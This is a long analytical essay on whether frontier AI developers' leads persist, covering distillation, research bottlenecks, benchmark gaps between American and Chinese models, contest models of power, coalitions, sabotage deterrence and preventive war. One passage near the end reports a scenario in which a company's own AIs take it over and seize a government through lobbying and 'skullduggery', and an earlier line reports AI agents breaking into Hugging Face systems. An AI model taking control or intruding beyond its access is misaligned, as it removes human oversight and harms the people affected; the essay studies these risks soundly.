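A distilled model may also be weaker than its test scores suggest. Such models often do worse on questions that need a lot of factual knowledge, and developers may train them with particular tests in mind. A follower also can't learn everything from finished answers. To get strong reasoning across many kinds of tasks, it generally has to train its own model by trial and error, which takes compute and a large collection of practice problems.

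### Using the leader's model as a researcher

In distillation, a follower trains its model on the outputs of the leader's model. In Whitfill's argument from the first section, the follower instead uses the leader's model to do research, and builds the next generation without having paid to develop the earlier ones. The follower could even take the lead if its next model came out first.

If this is right, recursive self-improvement makes a lead harder to keep. Each release gives customers the benefit of all the research behind it, including research done by earlier AIs.

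The follower would still need to pay for the model's work. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026. A company whose 500 researchers each used that much every day would spend about $440 million a year, whereas OpenAI pays only the cost of running the model. The follower would also need compute to run the experiments the model suggests and to train the successor.

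A leader can restrict the follower more directly by keeping its best model for itself. It could sell an older or more specialized version, limit how much work each customer can buy, or hide the model's reasoning so that nobody can train on it. OpenAI already hides the full reasoning of its models.

Anthropic's recent models show that the delay before release can be substantial. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found three new internal models, which finished training between July and October. None had been released when METR published its report in November, so Anthropic could have been using the first for three months or more while competitors had no access to it. Staff felt twice as productive with the best internal model as they had a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

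A release delay of a few months weakens Whitfill's argument but doesn't defeat it. The follower can still build on each model once it comes out, so it lags by the delay plus the time it needs to build a successor. If each takes three months, the follower is six months behind the leader's best internal model. It would fall further behind in time only if the delay kept growing, but it would fall further behind in capability as progress sped up.

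Secrecy is expensive while developers depend on customers and investors. A company that withholds its best model loses sales to any rival that releases one, and followers may find the rival's model almost as useful. To keep followers from benefiting, several leading companies would therefore have to withhold their best models at once. This is more likely if they can earn enough from older models, if a government pays for the research, or if their chips are better used running AI researchers than serving customers.

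Theft would get around these restrictions. A follower that stole the leader's trained parameters could run the model itself and would reach the leader's level almost immediately. But with a tenth of the leader's compute, it could run only about a tenth as many copies of the model to do research, so it would probably fall behind again.

Companies also have to decide how much to reveal about their methods. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the company's cuts to METR's report by saying that the details might give others "a road map" for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's pretraining figures show competitors where it stands, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was urgent enough to justify publishing the figures.

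### Bottlenecks

Even if one developer has much better AI, its self-improvement rate may stay close to its rivals' because AI can't speed up some parts of research. For example, AI might make some of developer A's research ten times as fast and the same part of developer B's three times as fast, while the rest takes both developers as long as before.

| Share of research that AI speeds up | A's overall speed | B's overall speed | A relative to B |
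|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 2.5 times | 2.1 |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 2.9 times | 3.1 |

When AI speeds up only half of the work, A's much better AI gives it a 20% advantage. This follows from Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a program gains from speeding up one part of it. As AI takes over the rest of the work, A's advantage over B grows even if their AIs stay the same.

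One bottleneck at Anthropic has been human code review, The Decoder reported in an article on the company's forecasts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's concern that hard-to-automate tasks will take up more of its researchers' time. OpenAI also expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, when researchers had both better coding agents and more compute, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

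METR saw no serious bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. But it changed its mind several times during the investigation and isn't confident in this conclusion.

A shortage of compute for experiments equalises rates only between developers that have similar amounts of compute. OpenAI's and Anthropic's AIs might both suggest more ideas than the companies can test. MiniMax would reach that point much sooner, because it can test far fewer ideas. AIs that are good at research would then make compute more valuable and widen the difference between large and small developers.

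Epoch AI also argues that companies with more compute can run more copies of the best AIs to do their research, so they could pull ahead in capability even if the compute gap stayed at ten to one. In April, Epoch AI thought this effect was noticeable at most, but expected it to become important within a few years.

Training time affects developers more evenly. If a final training run takes three months at every company, better AI researchers can improve the resulting model but can't finish it much sooner. A developer with more chips can shorten the run to some extent, or train a larger model in the same time.

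Electricity shortages may slow the leading American developers more than their Chinese competitors. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centers will be short of about 49 gigawatts by 2028. China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, but this has helped Chinese developers little so far because they don't have enough chips to use it. If electricity shortages held back American data centers while China's chip supply kept improving, the two countries' compute would grow at more similar rates.

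Developers can also slow themselves down. OpenAI paused some of its training by trial and error after AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. In September, Amodei called on all frontier developers to improve their models more slowly, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea. Pachocki has since proposed limits on pretraining that all of them would agree not to cross until they could monitor their models better. A pause by one company lets the others gain on it, while a common limit would stop the leader first and give followers time to catch up.

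### Which differences are likely to last

The United States' advantage over China in access to chips is probably the most persistent difference. Epoch AI doubts that it will narrow much in the next two or three years, and Huawei can't quickly fix its problems with memory and manufacturing. Epoch AI also describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, which gives developers another reason to prefer Western ones. But sales of advanced chips to China or access to foreign clouds could reduce the difference within a year or two, and tighter controls could increase it.

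Differences in rate between the leading American companies look more temporary, because these companies buy from many of the same suppliers, hire from each other and can raise similar amounts of money. If Anthropic is now improving faster because AI does more of its research, its advantage in speed should last only until the others automate as much of their own research, unless Anthropic keeps finding better ways to use AI.

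A temporary advantage in pace can create a lasting lead. Suppose one company doubles its pace nine months before its rival does. During those nine months, it gains an extra nine months of progress at the old pace. Once the rival has also doubled its pace, it needs four and a half months to cover that distance. The first company keeps this lead until something reverses it.

Some of the forces that now keep developers close together may be temporary. Human reviewers will slow everyone down less as AI takes over their work, and followers will gain less from distillation if leaders stop selling their best models. Physical limits will last longer. Better software can't easily remove the time it takes to train models or to build chip factories and power plants, but these delays hold back a developer less if it already has the chips and power it needs.

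## What the measured gaps between developers show

Despite large differences in compute between developers, the best followers have mostly stayed within a year of the leader since 2023. Some of the available measures show the gap growing, while others show it shrinking.

### When competition makes developers converge

Raman and colleagues measured how developers catch up with each other and worked out when catching up leads to equality. In their model, developers invest in several capabilities, such as coding, maths and creative writing. A developer's reward is the share of head-to-head comparisons its model wins, minus the cost of its investment. The developer chooses its investment each period without planning ahead.

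They prove that every gap shrinks to zero if two conditions hold. One is diminishing returns, meaning that as a developer's total investment grows, the benefit of each extra unit falls towards zero. The other is a catch-up condition. Let g be a developer's gap behind the best model in one capability, and Δ the amount by which it improves in that capability in the next period. Added up over all developers and capabilities, these must satisfy

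sum of (g × Δ) ≥ β × sum of g²

for some fixed β above zero. This holds, for example, if every developer always closes at least a fraction β of its distance to the leader's present level.

The proof starts from the fact that nobody can win more than 100% of comparisons, so investing beyond a certain amount per period never pays. With diminishing returns, this limited investment buys smaller and smaller improvements. The catch-up condition implies that

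overall gap ≤ overall improvement ÷ β

where each overall figure is the square root of a sum of squares. As the improvements shrink to zero, the gaps have to shrink too.

Developers converge in this model because all of them, including the leader, eventually stop improving. Suppose the leader gains 10 points with every release, and the follower gains 0.48 times the gap between them. The gap settles at about 21 points, because the follower then also gains 10 points per release. It falls to about 2 points only if the leader slows to 1 point per release. If the leader keeps improving, the gap stabilizes instead of closing, much as in Nelson and Phelps's model of copying. The theorem doesn't cover a period in which AI makes each improvement larger than the last. It also assumes a fixed limit on investment per period, but the leading companies' spending on compute has been growing several-fold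 a year.

Raman and colleagues also show how competition could produce the catch-up condition. They assume that the square of a trailing developer's returns on investment in a capability is at least a constant μ times the gap, so the minimum return rises as the gap widens. But returns have an upper limit, L, so this assumption rules out any gap larger than L² ÷ μ. The result helps explain why moderate gaps close, but it can't show that a leader will never get too far ahead to catch.

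### Catching up on LM Arena

The data come from LM Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. They cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. Raman and colleagues used the eight prompt categories available throughout that period.

The catch-up coefficient of 0.48 is based on the 106 times one of 12 developers replaced its top model. For every 10 points further behind a developer was in a category, its next model improved by 4.8 points more on average. The standard error is 0.12, and the coefficient was positive for 10 of the 12 developers. The coefficient was 0.46 in 2025 and 0.85 in 2026.

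Some apparent catch-up could be luck. If a model gets unfavourable votes by chance, it looks further behind than it is, and its successor then seems to have improved more than it did. To measure this effect, Raman and colleagues split 116,257 votes at random into two halves and rated the same models on each half. Any catch-up between the halves had to be luck, and its coefficient was only about 0.10. These votes cover four months of 2025 and three of the eight categories. The main estimate of 0.48 already includes a correction for noise, which lowered it by less than 0.01.

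It is less clear that followers were catching up by copying. When Raman and colleagues separated a developer's own previous score from its best rival's, a stronger rival did not predict a better next model (coefficient −0.08, standard error 0.12). If copying drove most of the improvement, a stronger rival should have helped. Developers may instead have been fixing their own weak spots, or following a poor release with a more typical one. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small benefit from copying.

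The regression also gives each developer its own baseline in each category. A coefficient of 0.48 could therefore mean that developers tend to return to their usual distance behind the leader, without that distance shrinking.

The gaps themselves are better evidence of convergence. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%. More releases from the same few companies could explain this, but the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold. A model 100 points behind wins 36% of its comparisons with the leader.

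Usage also became less concentrated. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, the effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. If developers' growth had differed only by luck, with no catch-up or new entrants, that number should have fallen. However, OpenRouter handles only part of AI use worldwide, and Epoch AI notes that most people who use Claude probably don't use it there.

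Developers kept different strengths and weaknesses even as their overall scores converged. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer scored consistently above or consistently below what its overall strength would predict, without switching in any quarter. For example, Anthropic's models were persistently weaker than predicted in the English category, and Cohere's were stronger in creative writing.

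Raman and colleagues don't claim that the leaderboard caused any of this. Competition and model development influence each other, and differences in votes may not translate into differences in useful work.

### How many months behind

Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models behind the frontier at four months in early 2026, as measured on its Capabilities Index. It also found that American developers had built every frontier model since 2023, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The Chinese lag has varied widely around that average, as the Epoch AI scores up to the end of July 2026 show. The last column gives the time since the frontier passed the best Chinese model's score.

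| Date | Best Chinese score | Best score overall | Gap in points | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2025 | 139.7 | 142.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 months |
| 31 August 2025 | 144.8 | 150.0 | 5.2 | 4.5 months |
| 31 December 2025 | 146.5 | 155.1 | 8.6 | 8.5 months |
| 15 July 2026 | 153.6 | 162.5 | 8.9 | 7 months |
| 31 July 2026 | 157.3 | 162.5 | 5.2 | 5 months |

China seemed to fall rapidly behind during 2025, but Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 brought the gap in points back to its August 2025 level. The scores are also uncertain, with 90% ranges of 154.7 to 159.7 for Kimi K3 and 159.3 to 165.8 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.

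The size of the lag also depends on how it is defined. DeepSeek's R1, the model in the first row, came out about a month after the frontier passed its score, but four months after the last frontier model that it beat.

The gap between the countries came from the lead of two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. At the end of July, Anthropic's best model scored 162.5 and OpenAI's scored 161.7. Google's best score was 154.6, Meta's 154.3 and xAI's 153.9, so all three were behind Moonshot and about level with DeepSeek. OpenAI built ten of the 13 models that set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026. Google built two and Anthropic one.

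### The releases of November 2026

Anthropic's lead over Moonshot grew from 12 points to 18 between late October and late November, at least on the Intelligence Index, a combination of nine tests run by the company Artificial Analysis. In late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 46, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports. OpenAI, Google and Meta were also ahead of the best Chinese model.

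Tom's Hardware suggests that China's lag could grow to nine months, from an earlier estimate of three to six for open models. That forecast depends partly on American companies making distillation harder. The article also treats a lag of six to seven months as a general difference in intelligence, but Barry measured it only for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

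The new gap may last longer than earlier ones because the United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, which has reportedly led Zhipu AI to delay releases. But a Chinese lag should look longest a few weeks after a major American release, and it can shrink quickly, as when Kimi K3 shortened it by more than two months in a single day.

### Why the measures disagree

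By contrast, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by just 2.7% on Arena in March 2026, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. The gap had been as small as 0.4% in February 2025. Caixin Global (2026) also reports that the gap has largely closed.

The percentage means very little. The two models' scores were 1,503 and 1,464, a difference of 39 points. Elo scores have no natural zero, so Arena could add 1,000 points to every model without changing any prediction, and the gap would fall from 2.7% to 1.6%. Only the difference in points matters, because it gives the odds that voters prefer one model to the other:

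odds = 10^(difference ÷ 400)

A difference of 39 points gives odds of 1.25 to 1, so the American model should win about 56% of comparisons. According to Epoch AI, voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini about as often. GPT-5 was 4 points ahead of GPT-5 mini on the Capabilities Index, which equals about three and a half months of progress at the recent pace. So a gap that sounds negligible as a percentage can be similar in size to the lags Epoch AI reports.

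Votes may also miss differences that matter for research. If two models both answer an ordinary question well, voters have little basis for preferring the more capable one. Kimi K3 was 5 points behind on the Capabilities Index, but NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that it topped Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its release.

Tests with correct answers have a similar problem once the best models get nearly everything right. Public questions can also end up in a model's training data, or a developer may train specifically for them. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, so its estimate may understate their lag.

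Artificial Analysis tried to address this in the October version of its Intelligence Index, which gives 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or hidden answers. IT之家 reports that the gap between the leading model and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12, even though the models hadn't changed. The 12-point gap counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as open, although its parameters weren't yet public. The leader was 26 points ahead of the best model that people could download. Private questions may not explain the whole increase, because the new version also gives more weight to long practical tasks.

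Government tests differ on whether trailing developers are catching up. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British AI Security Institute, found in July 2026 that open models' lag in cybersecurity had narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that China was falling further behind, and put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the frontier. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts the American finding with the Intelligence Index, which showed a steady gap at the time.

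Much of the disagreement about the present lag could come from which model is tested. On the Capabilities Index, DeepSeek V4 Pro was also more than eight months behind when it came out, but Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days earlier, was only five months behind. An agency that tests one prominent model measures that developer's lag, which may be longer than the country's.

None of these rankings includes unreleased models. If the leader uses its best model internally for three months before releasing it, and the follower releases its own at once, a public lag of four months is really seven. METR found that Anthropic had three unreleased models, so this concern is more than theoretical. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, so the effect on the gap between countries is uncertain.

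### From months to ratios

A constant lag in months also means a larger capability gap when progress speeds up. The best score on the Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 a year afterwards. According to Davidson and Houlden, effective compute grew roughly tenfold in a recent year. Suppose that 15 points correspond to a tenfold increase and that every point represents the same proportional increase. A follower that stays seven months behind would then trail by the following amounts.

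| Frontier's pace | Follower's gap | Leader's effective compute relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points a year | 4.7 points | 2.0 times |
| 15 points a year | 8.8 points | 3.8 times |
| 30 points a year | 17.5 points | 15 times |

The last row shows what would happen if the whole frontier sped up as much as METR thinks Anthropic's models have. To keep the gap at 8.8 points, a follower would have to cut its lag from 13 months to 7 and then to 3.5.

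The conversion is only an illustration. Nobody has shown that each point on the index stands for the same increase in effective compute, let alone in power.

### Which models the record fits

The record so far fits several of the earlier models. The acceleration of 2024 offers a rough test, because different assumptions about copying imply different lags afterwards. Suppose a follower that only copies was seven months behind when the frontier moved at 8 points a year. With the same conversion to effective compute, its lag would eventually be:

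| How copying responds | At 15 points a year | At 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| The delay stays the same | 7 months | 7 months |
| The rate of closing the gap stays the same | 5.7 months | 4.2 months |
| Copying speeds up as much as the frontier | 3.7 months | 1.9 months |

The first row also describes a follower that copies nothing and develops along the same path seven months later. At the present pace, the predictions differ by about three months, but China's measured lag varied between 1.5 and 8.5 months in 2025. The 2024 acceleration was therefore too small to show which prediction is right. The long-run average of seven months slightly favours a fixed delay, but it combines data from before and after the acceleration.

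The measured gaps fit less well with models in which followers fall behind without limit. China's gap in points was the same at the end of July 2026 as 11 months earlier, but under a hyperbolic law with no copying it should have kept widening. Developers on LM Arena also moved closer together, whereas luck alone, without catch-up, would tend to spread them out. Two or three years of data can't rule out either process if it works slowly.

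The data also come almost entirely from a period when people still led most AI research. Epoch AI found that frontier scores have risen linearly since September 2024. If each point represents a fixed proportional increase, this is ordinary exponential growth. Faster growth inside Anthropic would not appear in these scores until the company released the models responsible.

If public progress doubles, the three assumptions about copying imply lags of about seven, four and two months. These are far enough apart that averaging the lag over a year or two could distinguish them. If the lag stayed near seven months, the leader's advantage in effective compute would grow to about four times its present size, while a lag near two months would halve it to about 2.

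## How a lead in capability becomes power over others

A leader can keep exactly the same capability ratio over a rival and still gain power over it, because power depends on how a contest between them would end. Economists and biologists use contest success functions to turn each side's resources into its chance of winning. A common version bears the name of the economist Gordon Tullock:

p = xA^m ÷ (xA^m + xB^m)

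Here p is A's chance of winning, xA and xB are the two sides' capabilities, and m sets how strongly the ratio of xA to xB affects p. If A is 1.26 times as capable as B, it has a 56% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 91% chance when m is 10.

| Capability ratio | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.26 | 53% | 56% | 67% | 91% |
| 2 | 59% | 67% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 67% | 80% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

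*Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) points out that multiplying both sides' resources by the same factor leaves A's chance of winning unchanged. Equal growth rates therefore preserve the balance of power as long as m stays constant, but AI could change m. If A stays twice as capable as B while m rises from 1 to 3, A's chance of winning rises from 67% to 89%. If A goes from twice to four times as capable as B while m falls from 1 to 0.5, its chance stays at 67%.

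Not every contest depends on the ratio. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the race between a frontrunner and a laggard with a logistic function:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

Δ is the frontrunner's advantage and σ is the level of technological uncertainty. If Δ is the logarithm of the capability ratio, this is Tullock's formula with m equal to 1/σ. If Δ is the absolute gap, growth at the same rate raises the leader's chance of winning. For example, the two developers in the first section's table start at 2 and 1 and both double every year. If σ is 1, A's chance of winning rises from 73% to 98% in two years, although A remains twice as capable as B.

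### What makes a small lead decisive

Luck and uncertainty lower m, and repetition raises it. If A has a 56% chance of winning each of 101 independent battles, it has about an 88% chance of winning most of them. A long cyber conflict with thousands of separate attacks might therefore reward a slight advantage much more than a single surprise attack would.

m is also lower when AI is only one of several things that matter. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) notes that contests often depend on a combination of factors, such as quality, reputation and earlier investment. Suppose that military strength depends 30% on AI and 70% on conventional forces, in the sense that doubling AI capability multiplies strength by 2^0.3. A twofold lead in AI is then worth only a 23% lead in strength, and a rival with a larger army could cancel it out.

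The value of a lead also depends on how much more the winner gets than the loser. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives the winner a payoff of 1 and the loser a payoff of 1 − W, so if W is 0.1, the loser gets 90% as much as the winner. Companies often split a market this evenly, and a slightly worse model can still earn a lot of money. In a war for a country's survival, W may be close to 1.

A state could win every battle against a nuclear-armed rival and still be unable to dictate terms to it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue others without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overcome deterrence too. Only a strategic monopoly would let the leading state dictate terms to a nuclear-armed rival.

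It is unclear whether a lead in AI could protect a state from nuclear retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers or enable missile defences to stop every incoming missile. It also cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence. The leader would need almost perfect success, because if a rival launched 1,000 warheads and the leader stopped 99% of them, ten would still get through.

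AI might also strengthen actors who are far behind. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) includes expert papers on whether advanced AI would change the nuclear balance or mainly spread destructive capabilities to more people. If it mainly spreads them, a leader could extend its lead and still become less secure.

### How long a lead has to be

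Kokotajlo tried to estimate from history how far ahead a state must be to dominate the others. He compared states using Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means about a 91% chance of winning. In Tullock's formula, that chance requires a 1.26-fold lead if m is 10 and a tenfold lead if m is 1. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have been about 400 points ahead of the whole world of 1910.

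Some of his evidence comes from navies. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete about a decade later. By obsolete, he meant roughly that one ship of the new type could defeat a whole fleet of the old type. He thought the same was true of fighter planes built 30 years apart, and he noted that small, technologically advanced nations had often beaten large empires.

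Kokotajlo concluded that a 30-year lead would have been enough to take over the world during and after the Industrial Revolution, though not for much of earlier history. He conjectured that if AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 3 to 0.3 years would be enough. He saw at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would gain the ability to dominate, even if progress was gradual.

The conjecture follows from arithmetic if dominance requires a fixed capability ratio. At 3% growth a year, a 30-year lead gives a ratio of about 2.4. If the growth exponent is ten times as large, a three-year lead gives the same ratio. Two states that stay three years apart could therefore go from near parity to domination because both sped up equally.

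But nobody has shown that the required ratio stays fixed. When a reader suggested tying dominance to the lead in ideas instead of time, Kokotajlo replied in the comments on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that there was probably a better model along those lines. He said it would be good confirmation if data showed that the lead needed for dominance had shrunk as fast as idea production had grown.

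The comparison with 1939 also leaves out supply chains. Germany's tanks needed more fuel, steel and spare parts than Europe could have supplied in 1910. The German army of 1939, if sent back to 1910, might have conquered western Europe before its supplies ran out, or it might have stopped halfway. When the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, most serious weapons there dated from the war of the 1980s. The United States had a technological lead of more than a decade and still suffered a political defeat.

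An AI developer would gain less power from a lead if its research sped up more than its factories did. If it has a new weapon six months before anyone else, it can use only as many as it can build in that time. Designing weapons faster doesn't help much if the factory still produces ten a month.

Christiano had doubted that a small project could out-research the world, but he accepted part of Kokotajlo's argument. According to *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he agreed that a major world power could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that doing so would take less time as progress accelerated. He didn't think this applied to smaller entities such as companies.

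Kokotajlo answered that small groups often gain control of large ones. He thought a company might take over the American government through AI-enhanced lobbying, activism and perhaps "some skullduggery" rather than war. He usually imagined that the company's own AIs had already taken over the company. The contest with the government would be political, so the size of the American army would give the government little protection.

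### Coalitions and sabotage

A leader's rivals can join forces. Suppose A's capability is 1.26, B's and C's are each 1, and m is 10. A has a 91% chance of beating either rival alone, but only a 1% chance of beating both if they can add their capabilities together. If m is 1, A's chance against both is 39%. A higher m therefore makes a small lead more decisive, but it also makes a coalition against the leader more effective.

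Kokotajlo uses the Second World War as an example. He estimated that in 1941 the Axis powers were about 300 Elo points below the rest of the world combined, which implies a 15% chance of winning, although Germany alone had been far stronger than Poland.

Armies, chips and factories are easier to pool than AI models. Combining two models that are six months out of date doesn't produce a current one. A coalition could pool its compute to train a better model, but that takes time and requires its members to trust each other with the result. Kokotajlo also pointed out that a successful coalition is just another project and could itself end up dominating everyone else.

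Coalitions can also shift the balance of power suddenly. In the example, if C abandons B and joins A, A's chance of winning rises from 1% to more than 99%, although nobody's capability has changed. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* makes the same general point and describes a study of 30 randomly chosen civil wars, in which Fearon and David Laitin found that changes in foreign support for one side were associated with the end of the fighting.

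Rivals can also slow the leader down. If sabotage stops the leader's research for three months, a follower that was three months behind catches up without improving any faster. Sabotage is therefore especially useful to a follower that can match the leader's growth rate but not exceed it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to use this threat to prevent a race. They call their proposal mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Each state would hold back from trying to build superintelligence because it would expect the others to disable its project with covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks on data centers.

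Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think that deterring rivals by threatening to attack their AI projects deserves study, but they see several ways it could fail. Better algorithms and chips don't depend on one large data center, so attacks on data centers could delay progress without stopping it for good. Leading projects might also use AI to fix their security flaws. If cyberattacks no longer worked, a state would have only missiles left, and it might fire them at the wrong site because it misjudged what a rival was training there. Deterrence also requires every important government to believe the threat and understand which actions would trigger it.

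*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* reaches no conclusion on whether MAIM or an unrestrained race would be more likely to cause a nuclear war. It proposes replacing threats of attack with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, similarly argue that the United States should make its AI ecosystem more resilient and learn to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, whatever course the race takes. Such defences would lower m in the contest function, making it less dangerous to be slightly behind.

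### Fighting before the balance shifts

A state that expects to become weaker may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why this can happen even if each side knows the other's strength exactly and both would prefer a peaceful deal.

Suppose A and B are equally strong today, and a war would destroy 10% of whatever they are dividing. B expects A's chance of winning to rise to 91%, as it would if A gained a 1.26-fold lead and m were 10. If B fights now, it can expect 45% of the original value. If it waits, A will be able to expect 82% from fighting and won't settle for less, which leaves B at most 18%.

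A permanent equal split would be better for both, because each would keep 50% instead of an expected 45%. A can promise this today, but nothing forces it to keep the promise once it is stronger. Even giving B everything for a short time before the shift wouldn't make up for B's losses afterwards. B therefore attacks before A has gained any advantage.

If both states care enough about the future, the weakening state prefers war whenever

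s(1 − d) > d

where s is the expected rise in the other state's chance of winning and d is the share of the value that war would destroy. In the example, s is 41 percentage points, so B attacks if war would destroy less than 29%. If m were 1, the same 1.26-fold lead would shift A's chance by only 6 points, and B would attack only if war would destroy less than about 5%. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough, which is one reason nuclear-armed states might accept even a severe loss of relative power.

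Equal growth rates don't remove this danger. Suppose A is always 1.26 times as capable as B, but AI becomes so important in war that m rises from 1 to 10. A's chance of winning then rises by 35 percentage points, so B has nearly as much reason to attack as it would if A had just gained its whole lead.

A first-strike advantage can also cause war between states whose power isn't changing. If attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by 10 percentage points and being attacked first lowers it by 10, a state that waits can end up with a chance 20 points lower than if it had attacked. Powell's condition then implies that patient states fight if war would destroy less than about 17% of what they are fighting over. He also notes that a state may prefer war if deterring its rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. An arms race that neither side can win could eventually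 become that expensive.

Powell's original argument concerns large, rapid shifts, but *Commitment and conflict*, a dissertation on the same problem, finds that relatively slow shifts may also lead to preventive war. Small differences in growth rates could therefore matter if states expect them to last.

In his later chapter, Powell acknowledges that his condition seems to require a very large shift in power. Governments might prevent such a shift by spending more on weapons, and most of the models don't explain where shifts come from. The best statistical evidence he found comes from American state politics, which is very different from war between nuclear powers. For example, parties that expect to lose control of a legislature are more likely to make their policies hard to change by giving the governor a stronger veto.

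### Would anyone start a war over AI?

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a government would attack a rival's AI program. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not destroy the program. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think a government might take that risk if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast, as the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis.

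Governments' beliefs about relative AI capability could matter more than the real ratio. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments might look at the same evidence and both expect to win. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examine which conditions make an attack more likely. According to RAND's summary of their work, *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty about AI could increase the pressure to attack but could also discourage leaders from taking big risks. The newsletter Import AI (2025) points out that telling policymakers how powerful AI could become might itself make war more likely.

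The leader could try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might convince other countries that it wouldn't use AI to threaten their survival. Breaking a public promise would have serious consequences today, but they might seem trivial to a country that had become overwhelmingly powerful. The people in charge, or their intentions, could also change.

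Patell and Guest think a promise might still help, because rivals wouldn't be certain that the United States could gain a decisive advantage or would want to use it. A modest reassurance might be enough to make them wait. The promise also wouldn't have to last forever if rivals expected to catch up. A rival has more reason to wait if it stays a fixed length of time behind the leader and AI progress has a ceiling than if it expects to fall behind for good.

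### Power transitions and the nuclear monopoly

Political scientists have long blamed uneven growth for wars between states. The best-known version is A. F. K. Organski's power transition theory, developed in the 1950s and 1960s. He argued that industrialization can change the distribution of power faster than the international order adapts, and that a rising challenger may then come into conflict with the dominant state. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) link this explanation to Powell's because differences in economic or military growth produce the shifts in power that lead to preventive war.

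The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But the United States overtook Britain around the same time without a war between them, so a change in rank doesn't make war inevitable. The theory is also not enough to predict what equal rates of improvement among AI developers would do. If American and Chinese AI improved equally fast, neither country would overtake the other in AI, but both might overtake countries that are now stronger than either in some other respect, or leave former equals such as the European powers far behind.

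The American nuclear monopoly of 1945–49 is perhaps the closest precedent for a decisive technological lead, yet it didn't allow the United States to dictate terms to its main rival. The Soviet Union tightened its control over eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before it had tested its own atomic bomb.

Some people considered using the American nuclear monopoly while it lasted. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s, the United States also seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program. It attacked neither country, and both developed nuclear weapons.

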